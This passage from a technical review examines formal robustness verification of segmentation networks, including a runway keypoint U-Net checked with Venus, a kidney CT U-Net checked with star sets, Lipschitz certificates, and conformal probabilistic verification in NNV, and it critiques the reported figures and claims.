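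Kouvaros and colleagues analysed the U-Net but not the geometric step. They used Venus, a verifier that an earlier study led by Kouvaros had applied to two other Boeing systems, an object detector and a neural controller. Venus bounds the outputs and splits the problem at unstable ReLUs until it reaches a limit set by the user. It then turns the remaining cases into mixed-integer linear programs, in which a binary variable indicates whether an unstable ReLU is active, and solves them with Gurobi.

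The team picked 20 images at random and ran Venus for up to three hours per query on a computer with a 12-core processor and 128 GB of memory. An image counts as robust if none of its 16 points can move to a different pixel. The third column below gives the ranges in grey levels, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Perturbation | Range | In grey levels | Robust | Non-robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
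| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | ±0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 0.05% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.005 | 0.5% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | ±0.05 | 5% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10⁻³ | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Venus decided every brightness and contrast query. These input sets have one free variable, while white noise has 12,544, one for each pixel. All 12 timeouts were for white noise at a radius of 10⁻³, where Venus proved none of the images robust. The study gives no results between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, so the largest noise radius that Venus can handle on this network could be anywhere in that range.

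The two images that failed the brightness test at ±0.0005 must also be non-robust to white noise of radius 0.001, because a uniform change of up to 0.0005 is a special case of that noise. They probably account for two of the eight white-noise counterexamples.

Such a small change in brightness can move a runway point probably because two neighbouring pixels in a heatmap have almost the same value, for example when the true point lies between them. Any change that reverses which value is higher counts as a failure, even though the point moves by only one pixel. That shift could still matter, because one pixel in the 112 × 112 image corresponds to about 36 × 28 pixels in the camera image. Kouvaros and colleagues expect the counterexamples to cause errors in the estimated position, but they do not report how large those errors would be.

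A property that tolerates small shifts would separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies keypoint detectors against limits on the error instead of requiring the exact pixel. Over-approximation affects the results more when these limits are strict, so the choice of limit affects how much a verifier can prove.

Kouvaros and colleagues also confined the perturbation to rectangles around the runway points. With noise of radius 0.01, Venus proved every image robust for rectangles of size 2 and none for rectangles of size 64. The smaller rectangles cover very little of the image, but the radius is a million times the largest radius proved for noise in the whole image. The local result is therefore more useful for checking whether, for example, faint dirt or glare near a runway corner could cause the network to make an error.

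### From a radius to a change in the scene

The study doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The proved noise radius of 10⁻⁸ is then about 1/400,000 of a grey level, and the radius at which the verifier failed is a quarter of a grey level. If the values run from 0 to 255, every noise and brightness range is 255 times smaller in grey levels. The scale doesn't affect the contrast ranges, because a 5% change is the same on both scales, provided that black is 0.

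The proofs also start from an image that has already been processed. The system converts the camera's 4,000 × 3,096 pixel image to greyscale and shrinks it to 112 × 112, so each pixel that reaches the network represents about 987 camera pixels.

If the system shrinks the camera image by averaging, noise of at most ε in that image causes noise of at most ε in the network's input, because an average cannot change by more than the largest change among the values it combines. A proof for the small image then also covers the large one. The same is true of uniform brightness and contrast changes, which averaging preserves except where bright areas saturate. Resizing methods that use negative weights, such as bicubic interpolation, can amplify noise slightly and need a separate calculation.

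By the same reasoning, a radius of 10⁻⁸ covers very little. If one camera pixel changes by one grey level, which no pilot or engineer would notice, the average of 987 pixels changes by about 0.004/987, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is 400 times the proved radius.

Rounding during preprocessing could amplify small changes to the image. If the software stores the small image in whole grey levels, a tiny change in the average can push a pixel to the next level. The input then changes by 0.004, four times the largest radius the study tested for noise in the whole image. One way to cover this effect is to treat resizing and rounding as part of the system and choose an input set wide enough to include every possible rounded image.

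### Rounding inside the network and the verifier

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the spacing halves each time the values halve. A pixel value above 0.125 (about grey level 32) therefore has no other 32-bit number within 10⁻⁸ of it. If the network reads 32-bit inputs, only darker pixels can vary within the proved radius.

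With 64-bit numbers, the input set does contain many different images, because adjacent numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The study does not report which format Venus or the aircraft software uses. With either format, the results at 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸ are mainly evidence that the extended verifier can process a network of this size from beginning to end.

Rounding also affects the calculations inside the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 gives 1, because the exact result lies halfway between two representable numbers and is rounded down. Adding 2⁻²⁴ again still gives 1. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 2⁻²³, and adding this to 1 gives 1 + 2⁻²³. A convolution adds up hundreds of products, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders. The same network can therefore produce slightly different logits on two machines,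 and if two logits are nearly equal, the label may differ.

A verifier is *floating-point sound* if its proofs remain valid despite such rounding. This involves two separate problems:

- **The verifier's own arithmetic.** The verifier has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Otherwise, an accumulated error could turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one and produce a false proof.
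- **The network's arithmetic.** The proof has to cover the values that the deployed software computes.

A sufficiently large margin solves the second problem. Suppose the verifier proves that, in exact arithmetic, the expected class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least m, and that rounding changes each logit by at most r. The computed difference is then at least m − 2r, so rounding cannot change the label if m is greater than 2r. Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit runs on some images gives a rough estimate of r, but not a guaranteed upper bound.

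Optimisation solvers introduce another tolerance. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, 100 times the noise radius of 10⁻⁸. If any of the runway proofs at that radius depended on Gurobi, they would need a stricter setting or an independent check. Proofs that use only bound propagation avoid this tolerance but are still subject to ordinary rounding.

The organisers of the verification competition face the same uncertainty when they check counterexamples. For 2026 they fixed the software versions and ran every check on a CPU. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one implementation and not in another.

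To be useful in practice, a radius should be well above the rounding error and at least as large as a change the camera can produce. Among the runway results, the brightness and contrast proofs at ±0.05 meet this standard most clearly if pixel values range from 0 to 1, but the white-noise proofs do not meet it.

### The kidney network

Stuart and Duggirala trained a three-dimensional U-Net on 30 cases from KiTS, a public collection of kidney scans. They shrank the scans from 128 × 128 × 128 voxels to 32 × 32 × 32, used only ReLU activations and removed the pooling layers. The network has about 460,000 ReLUs, roughly a quarter as many nonlinear units as the runway network, but more than twice as many input values.

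They verified it on three scans with the perturbations described earlier: darkening, beam hardening and small patches. Of 38 runs, 31 finished, four exceeded the one-week limit and three ran out of memory. The table shows selected results for the second scan.

| Perturbation | Generators at input | Generators at output | Voxels provably changed | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening above 240, factor 0.005 | 1 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 44 min |
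| Darkening above 200, factor 0.005 | 6 | 208 | 5 | 0 | 1 h 17 min |
| Darkening above 200, factor 0.015 | 6 | 518 | 5 | 0 | 14 h 47 min |
| Patch of size 1 | 1 | 58 | 1 | 0 | 46 min |
| Patch of size 3 | 3 | 1,118 | 39 | 3 | 159 h 7 min |
| Patch of size 5 | 5 | – | – | – | over a week |
| Beam hardening, loss of 50 to 51 | 1 | 1,278 | 27 | 1 | 83 h 31 min |
| Beam hardening, loss of 50 to 150 | – | – | – | – | out of memory |

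A run can take a long time even with few free variables. Beam hardening starts with one free variable, but it changes a whole slice of the scan at once, so it can make many ReLUs unstable. The larger patch starts with three generators and ends with 1,118 after nearly a week of computation.

The approximate star method was precise enough for these input sets, since no finished run left more than three of the 32,768 voxels undecided. Trading some precision for speed might therefore have helped, although looser bounds can also add generators and use more memory.

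The shortest runs suggest another way to save time. Stuart and Duggirala describe solving two linear programs for every ReLU, or about 920,000 in total, which is roughly 350 per second over a 44-minute run. The smallest final set, for the first scan, had only 18 generators, so very few ReLUs can have been unstable. Estimating each ReLU's input range first, as NNV does, would probably have shown that most of the others were stable without solving any linear programs.

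Another option for beam hardening is to split the range of its single variable, for example by dividing a loss of 50 to 150 into 100 ranges of width 1, each with a much smaller set to store. This might still be slow, since one such range took between 15 and 84 hours, and the run that failed also changed more slices. But the ranges are independent, so several computers could share the work.

Three generators seem too few for the patches. A cube with sides of three voxels contains 27 voxels, and each would need its own generator to vary independently. Either the patch is smaller than the description suggests or groups of voxels share a generator. If they share generators, the proof covers only coordinated changes within the cube.

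### What "provably misclassified" means for the scans

The description of darkening is ambiguous too. Stuart and Duggirala write that the intensity is "reduced by a factor of [0, ε]", which could mean that a voxel loses at most a fraction ε of its intensity. But in their example, described earlier, the voxel keeps at most that fraction and becomes almost black.

The results fit the example. Darkening voxels above 200 provably changes five labels in the second scan, which would be impossible if the input set contained the original scan. The number is the same for factors of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015, as expected if blacking out the voxels causes the changes and their remaining brightness hardly matters. The test therefore simulates a few failed voxels more closely than a slightly underexposed scan.

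The kidney size mentioned earlier probably varies because the column for kidney voxels "in reference image" counts the voxels that the network labels as kidney *after* the perturbation. For the second scan, this count ranges from 125 to 152.

The counts support this explanation. Each voxel that changes label raises or lowers the kidney count by one, so the count switches between odd and even if, and only if, an odd number of voxels change. In the second scan, the count is 151 with no changes, 152 with one and 148 with five. Every run without undecided voxels follows this rule in all three scans. The second kidney therefore has 151 voxels in the original scan, and the first probably has 167 or 169, not the 158 listed for the strongest darkening test.

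The correction hardly affects the fragility scores, most of which already seem to use a fixed count. For the larger patch in the second scan, the reported score of 0.28 is the sum of 39 changed and three undecided voxels, divided by 151. Dividing by the listed count of 126 would give 0.33.

A voxel counts as "provably misclassified" only if, for every scan in the set, its label differs from the one the network gave it on the original scan. The labels are not compared with a doctor's annotation, so a changed label could even be correct. Because the label must differ for every scan, running the network once on any scan in the set would reveal all 39 changes caused by the patch, in far less than 159 hours.

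The long analysis is useful because it establishes a limit that testing could not, however many scans were tried. It proves that at most 42 voxels can change label for any scan in the set, and that the other 32,726 always keep theirs.

Stuart and Duggirala summarise their results by saying that changing less than 3% of the voxels can cause up to 20% to be misclassified. The 3% fits beam hardening in one slice, which has 1,024 voxels (3.1% of the scan), including edge voxels that don't change. The 20% is relative to the kidney's size, not the whole scan, and some runs exceed it. Beam hardening reached 33% in the third scan, and darkening 50 voxels in the first scan reached 25%.

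They note that the network is smaller than those in clinical use, and estimate that scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels would require a method at least a thousand times more efficient. This estimate is low, since such a scan has 4,096 times as many voxels and would probably also need more generators.

### Larger images and larger networks

Massena and colleagues avoid set propagation by training networks with a known *Lipschitz constant* L: if the input changes by a distance d, the logits change by at most L · d. Distance here is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If the largest logit at a pixel leads the second-largest by M, the pixel keeps its label for every change smaller than

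M / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 arises because the smallest change that erases the lead M lowers one logit by M/2 and raises the other by M/2. One ordinary run of the network gives the lead, so computing the certificate takes almost no extra time.

On street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the method took about 0.1 seconds per image and guaranteed a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 0.1. This radius limits the change to the image as a whole, so one colour value can change by about 25 grey levels, or all 3.1 million can change by about 0.014 each. Noise that changed every value by one grey level would require a radius of about 7.

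The guarantee is much weaker for small objects. For people, the network's IoU is 47.4% on unperturbed images, but the guaranteed IoU at the same radius is 3.8%. The constraint also reduces ordinary accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained two versions of the network for accuracy, the constrained one reached a mean IoU of 51.8%, compared with 64.6% for the unconstrained one. The constrained version's labels were too fragile for useful guarantees, so they trained the certified networks to trade some accuracy for larger margins.

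This approach suits a team that can train a new network, but it cannot verify an existing one. Hashemi and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN and NNV on three ordinary networks: two U-Nets with 5.5 and 14.8 million parameters, and BiSeNet, a street-scene network with 12.5 million. Both tools ran out of memory on a computer with 512 GB of RAM and 48 GB of GPU memory. The input sets were also large, with noise in the whole image or in tens of thousands of pixels. A brightness set with one variable might still be feasible on the smallest of these networks.

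### Claims to be first or largest

Several of these papers describe their work as the first or largest of its kind. The claims are mostly compatible, but some need qualification.

Kouvaros and colleagues say they are the first to show that verifiers can handle U-Nets of up to two million parameters, and that their networks are at least ten times as large as earlier ones. Their figures do not support a factor of ten. Compared with the 2021 digit networks, the runway network has about 3.4 times as many layers and 2.3 times as many input pixels. Its output is about four times as large if it has 20 channels, as they report, but they describe only 16 heatmaps. It also has at least four times as many nonlinear units as the Carvana U-Nets from the 2022 competition, which they do not discuss.

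Stuart and Duggirala claim the first robustness verification of neural networks for medical imaging. This may be true of methods that cover every image in a set, but Massena and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on certified medical segmentation that relies on random sampling. Stuart and Duggirala also say that their kidney network has at least ten times as many ReLUs as networks trained on CIFAR, a family of small-photo datasets. This holds for many of those networks, but Müller and colleagues list one in the 2022 competition with 286,820 ReLUs, more than half as many as the kidney network.

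Verifiers have handled larger networks outside segmentation. The same competition included VGG16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, on input sets with as few as one free variable. The runway study's record therefore applies only to segmentation, and mainly to its brightness and contrast sets. For independent noise in every pixel, the strongest results at a visible scale are still the Carvana proofs, which cover changes of at least one full grey level on a network less than a quarter the size of the runway study's.

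## What to do when set propagation does not finish

When star-set or bound propagation runs out of time or memory, NNV now offers a fallback that doesn't propagate a set through the large network. The fallback runs the network on thousands of randomly perturbed images and builds a set that contains nearly all the outputs such images produce. It uses *conformal inference*, which bounds the error on the next draw using the errors in one sample. NNV stores this *conformal reachable set* as a star set and can check it with its usual routines. However, Tumlin and colleagues warn that the set isn't an over-approximation, so it may omit the outputs of some inputs.

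### Building a set from samples

The user first chooses a probability distribution over the input set, for example by drawing each noise coefficient uniformly between its bounds. The method then has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw perturbed images and run the network on them.
2. **Fit a surrogate.** Use the outputs to build a simpler function whose reachable set is easy to compute.
3. **Measure its errors.** Draw new images, the *calibration sample*, and subtract the surrogate's output from the network's output for each one.
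4. **Enlarge the set.** Widen the surrogate's reachable set enough to cover all but the very worst of these errors.

VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* explains how to do this in NNV, which trains a linear or ReLU surrogate in Python.

Each calibration image gives one error per logit, and the method condenses them into a single score:

R = the largest value of |qₖ| / τₖ over all logits k

Here qₖ is the error in logit k, and τₖ is the largest error in that logit on images drawn before calibration. A score of 1.2 means the error in the worst logit was 20% above its earlier maximum. The method sorts the scores, takes one near the top as the threshold R*, and allows each logit an error of up to τₖR*.

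Because the score is a maximum, the bound holds for all logits together. Bounding each logit separately would not work at this scale. A street scene from the CamVid dataset gives 8,294,400 logits, so even a 0.1% chance of failure for each would add up to more than 8,000, and a bound on a probability is useless if it is above 1.

### The two-level guarantee

An unlucky calibration sample could contain only easy images and produce a threshold that is too low, so the guarantee has two probabilities. *Coverage* is the probability that the output for a newly drawn image falls inside the set. *Confidence* is the probability that the calibration sample produces a set with at least that coverage.

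With m calibration images and the ℓ-th smallest score as the threshold, the guarantee is

Pr[ Pr[output in set] > p ] > 1 − F(p)

where p is the required coverage and F is the cumulative distribution function of the Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution. The formula doesn't depend on the network or on how its outputs are distributed.

Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration images for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. This is exactly the smallest number that works when the threshold is the second-largest score. Coverage then falls short only if fewer than two calibration images come from the worst 0.1% of the distribution, ranked by score. The chances are:

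- no such image: 0.999⁹²³⁰ ≈ 0.000098
- exactly one: 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.000902

They add up to just under 0.001, which gives a confidence of 99.9%. The same calculation gives the sample sizes for other targets:

| Coverage and confidence, each | Images needed, largest score as threshold | Images needed, second-largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 459 | 662 |
| 99.9% | 6,905 | 9,230 |
| 99.99% | 92,099 | about 117,600 |

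Using the second-largest score takes more images but prevents a single outlier from widening the whole set.

For segmentation, the guarantee means that in at least 99.9% of random draws, all the pixels marked robust keep their labels at the same time. The calibration images must be independent of those used to fit the surrogate, because otherwise the surrogate would look more accurate than it is. They must also come from the same distribution as the images the guarantee covers.

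Each guarantee covers perturbations of one original image, so the user has to calibrate again for each new image. In their larger tests, Hashemi and colleagues use 8,000 calibration images, which gives 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. They average the robustness value over 200 test images. If the calibration samples are independent, the chance that all 200 sets reach 99.9% coverage is only about 55%, although a set that misses the target may fall just short of it.

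### Box, ReLU surrogate and clipping block

The simplest version predicts the average output for every image instead of using a real surrogate, so the errors are deviations from the average and the reachable set is a box. Suppose two logits at a pixel average 2 and 1, and their largest earlier deviations are 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 1.2 scales these deviations to 0.6 and 0.24, which gives the ranges [1.4, 2.6] and [0.76, 1.24]. The ranges do not overlap, so the first class has the higher logit everywhere in the set.

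With the box, one erratic logit anywhere in the image can raise the threshold for all of them. A threshold of 2 would widen the same two ranges to [1, 3] and [0.6, 1.4], which overlap, so the pixel would become unknown. With a good surrogate, the threshold multiplies only the small prediction errors, so an outlier widens the ranges less.

In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Hashemi and colleagues use a small ReLU network as the surrogate. Training it to predict millions of logits directly would be difficult, so they first apply *principal component analysis*, which finds a few fixed patterns, each an array of logits, whose weighted sums approximate the sampled outputs. To keep the computation manageable, they use an iterative version that repeatedly finds the pattern that explains the most variation and subtracts its contribution from every output.

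The small network then only has to map the noise coefficients λ to the pattern weights. As VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* sets out, the surrogate is

g(λ) = A · g₂(λ)

where g₂ is the small ReLU network and the columns of A are the patterns. NNV computes a star set for g₂, multiplies it by A, which is an affine step, and adds the box of errors. This version suits perturbations with few coefficients. With tens of thousands, g₂ has just as many inputs, and for very high perturbation dimensions NNV falls back to the plain box.

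The later *clipping block* avoids this limit by using the large network's actual output instead of predicting from the coefficients. It reduces that output to pattern weights and moves it to the nearest point in the *convex hull* of the training outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull is therefore the surrogate's reachable set, however many pixels the perturbation affects. For a single logit with training outputs between 1 and 2, the clipping block would leave 1.7 unchanged and turn 2.1 into 2, an error of 0.1.

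Such a surrogate is useful here only because its reachable set is known and its errors are small. It would be pointless as a replacement for the network, since it has to run the network first. Finding the nearest point means solving an optimisation problem for each calibration image. Hashemi and colleagues minimise the largest error in any component, which makes the problem a linear program. Minimising the usual squared distance ran out of memory on retinal images, on a machine with 540 GB.

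Both surrogates capture how logits vary together, but the procedure that assigns the pixel verdicts loses that information by reducing the set to one interval per logit. Bounding the differences between logits would keep it. This is easy for the clipping block, because the smallest difference between two logits over the hull occurs at one of the training outputs. A program could check all of them (about 4,000 in these tests) and subtract the allowances for error from the smallest difference, without solving a linear program.

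### Results on large networks

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on lung X-rays, retinal scans from OCTA-500, and street scenes from CamVid and Cityscapes. In one set of experiments, they chose bright pixels at random and darkened each channel independently, at most to black. The table gives the pixel counts for one image from each of the first three datasets.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Output | Perturbed pixels | Version | Average time |
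|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 × 1 | 2,621 or 15,726 | clipping block | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 × 1 | 924 or 5,544 | clipping block | 9.8 min |
| CamVid | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 × 12 | 6,192 or 41,472 | clipping block | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 256 × 512 × 19 | whole image | plain box | 3.5 min |

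HRNetV2, the largest network, was the fastest to verify because its guarantee is weaker. It used only 921 calibration images and guarantees 99% coverage instead of 99.9%. The paper lists the confidence for HRNetV2 as 99.7%, but the Beta formula gives 99.9%.

The run time depends mostly on how long the network takes to process an image and on the number of samples. The size of the perturbation hardly affects it, whereas in a star-set analysis it can determine whether the run finishes. At 18.3 minutes per image, analysing 200 CamVid images for one perturbation takes about 61 hours. Memory use depends on the outputs rather than the generators, and 4,000 CamVid training outputs take about 133 GB in single precision.

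NNV's tutorial lists shorter times for three of the networks: 4 minutes for the lung network, 3.75 for the retinal network and 9 for the CamVid network. It doesn't specify which surrogate produced these times. It also reports a 5.4-minute run at 99.99% coverage on an M2NIST network with 6.8 million parameters.

NNV's star sets and α,β-CROWN both ran out of memory on UNet1, UNet2 and BiSeNet. The tutorial's summary suggests that both tools also failed on HRNetV2, but the paper reports no such run.

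Hashemi and colleagues also tested how loose the sets are on a million new perturbed versions of one CamVid image. Only about three in a million gave an output outside the computed logit ranges, far below the one in a thousand that the guarantee allows. Summed over all logits, the computed ranges were nearly twice as wide as those the million images produced. Some pixels marked unknown may therefore keep their labels under almost every random perturbation. The paper plots the robustness values for different perturbations but doesn't tabulate them.

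The tutorial compares the conformal method with *randomized smoothing*, which labels each pixel by a vote over many noisy copies of the image. On Cityscapes, it reports that the conformal method leaves less than 0.08% of pixels uncertified, compared with 5% to 39% for two smoothing methods. These percentages aren't directly comparable. The smoothing guarantee covers every image within the radius, but it applies to the voting network instead of the original one. The conformal guarantee applies to the original network, but only for randomly drawn images.

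### What random sampling leaves out

A conformal set can omit the images an attacker would choose. This matters most when the perturbation has many coefficients, because the effects of independent random changes largely cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

The CamVid test with 41,471 darkened pixels has 124,413 coefficients, one for each colour channel of each pixel. If each is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the difference between two logits changes by their sum, that change has a standard deviation of √(124,413/3), or about 204. Among 9,230 random images, the second-largest change would typically be about 3.7 standard deviations, or roughly 750. An attacker who sets every coefficient to 1 would get a change of 124,413, more than 160 times as large.

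A real network isn't linear, so the ratio would differ. But common attacks compute the harmful direction for each pixel and combine many small changes, so they can easily find images that random sampling would practically never produce. Raising coverage from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely help, since in this example it moves the threshold by less than one standard deviation.

For a brightness set, the gap is much smaller. If the single coefficient is uniformly distributed, 99.9% coverage means the omitted outputs come from at most 0.1% of the brightness range. An attacker could still search for that part of the range, but the analyst could also search for it by testing closely spaced brightness levels.

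The developers accept this limitation because the alternative is often no guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues describe probabilistic verification as a middle ground between exact methods, which do not scale, and testing, which gives no guarantees. Hashemi and colleagues argue that it can offer meaningful assurance where deterministic tools need too much computation. The method also works with any architecture because it only needs to run the network.

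This argument is convincing for random disturbances such as sensor noise, if the sampling distribution resembles the real noise. It is much weaker for attacks, even though the papers call the sampled images adversarial examples. Anyone who uses the method for security should also run a strong attack on the pixels it marks robust. If the attack changes their labels, the guarantee may still be true for the sampling distribution, but it does not cover deliberate attacks.

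When only the labels matter, a simpler test gives the same kind of guarantee. The user selects the pixels whose labels never change in a first sample, then draws 9,230 new images. If at most one of these images changes any selected label, then with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of draws leave every selected label unchanged. This test needs no surrogate or logit bounds, so it is a useful baseline. A conformal set is worth the additional work when the user needs to check other properties of the logits or use the set in further star-set analysis.

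### Bounds from a Lipschitz constant

A team that can train a new network has a deterministic alternative in the Lipschitz method of Massena and colleagues. The previous section gave the certificate for a single pixel, a safe radius of R = M / (√2 · L), where M is the lead of the highest logit and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The certificate for a whole image combines these radii. Changing the labels of n pixels in the same image requires a perturbation of at least

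√(R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ²)

so the worst case consists of the pixels with the smallest radii. Suppose an image has three pixels with radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12. Changing the first two takes at least √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and changing all three takes at least 0.13. At a radius of 0.045, either of the first two labels might change, but not both in the same image.

The formula gives lower bounds on the worst-case performance and the generalised robustness radius defined earlier. For pixel accuracy, a pixel that is already misclassified has a radius of 0. Without a hand-labelled mask, the same calculation can certify how many labels stay unchanged.

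Massena and colleagues compare their certificates on Cityscapes with SegCertify, a randomized smoothing method. They count pixels on which SegCertify abstains as errors.

| Radius | Method | Network runs per image | Guaranteed pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
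| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify outperforms the Lipschitz bound with enough runs, but it takes about 600 times as long and its certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The two methods used different networks, so the results in the table depend on the accuracy of the networks as well as the tightness of the certificates. When both methods were applied to the same network for photographs of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 samples per image to outperform the Lipschitz bound.

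The weak guarantees for small objects, noted earlier for a radius of 0.1, begin at much smaller radii. The guaranteed IoU for people is 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and 11.4% at 0.05. For a network that finds polyps in endoscopy images, the certificate at a radius of 0.1 does not rule out an attack that hides 61% of the polyp pixels. The guarantees are weak partly because the method assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the logits up to the limit. Many such changes may not correspond to any real image, and the gap between the certificates and actual attacks widened as the radius grew.

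The certificate depends on a small, known L, which ordinary networks lack. Massena and colleagues constrain each linear layer so that it cannot amplify changes. They also scale down the results where branches meet, and replace batch normalisation with a layer that only centres the values. Standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, so the approach does not extend directly to transformers. With batches of 30 images, training took 2.4 times as long as for an ordinary network, but with batches of 100 it took only 9% longer. The loss of accuracy described earlier is a greater drawback than the extra training time.

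### Choosing among the four options

| Option | Works on an existing network? | Covers every image in its set? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller input set | yes | yes | no result for the images left out |
| Smaller network | no | yes | possibly lower accuracy |
| Conformal set | yes | no, only most random draws | no protection against attacks |
| Lipschitz bound | no | yes | lower accuracy, weak results for small objects |

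Shrinking the input set is usually the best first choice, because it leaves the network unchanged and keeps the full guarantee. Reducing the number of free variables makes more sense than shrinking the radius until it no longer matches any real change. Varying only brightness, contrast or a small patch around an important object may be enough to answer the practical question.

If the noise has to cover the whole image, the right method depends on whether someone might choose the noise deliberately. If the noise is random and the network already exists, a conformal set is reasonable, and the label test above shows whether a simpler method would do. The reported results should include the sampling distribution as well as the coverage and confidence, which mean little without it.

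Retraining is more reliable against deliberate attacks. For simple images, a smaller network with fewer ReLUs at full resolution is suitable, and star sets or bound propagation can then verify the important properties. For large street scenes, a Lipschitz network is more realistic if its ordinary accuracy is acceptable and its certificates are adequate for the important classes.

If the network is large and fixed, and an attacker can change every pixel, none of the four options gives the guarantee the user wants. Attacks can show that particular labels are fragile, but if they fail to change a pixel's label, that pixel's robustness remains unknown.
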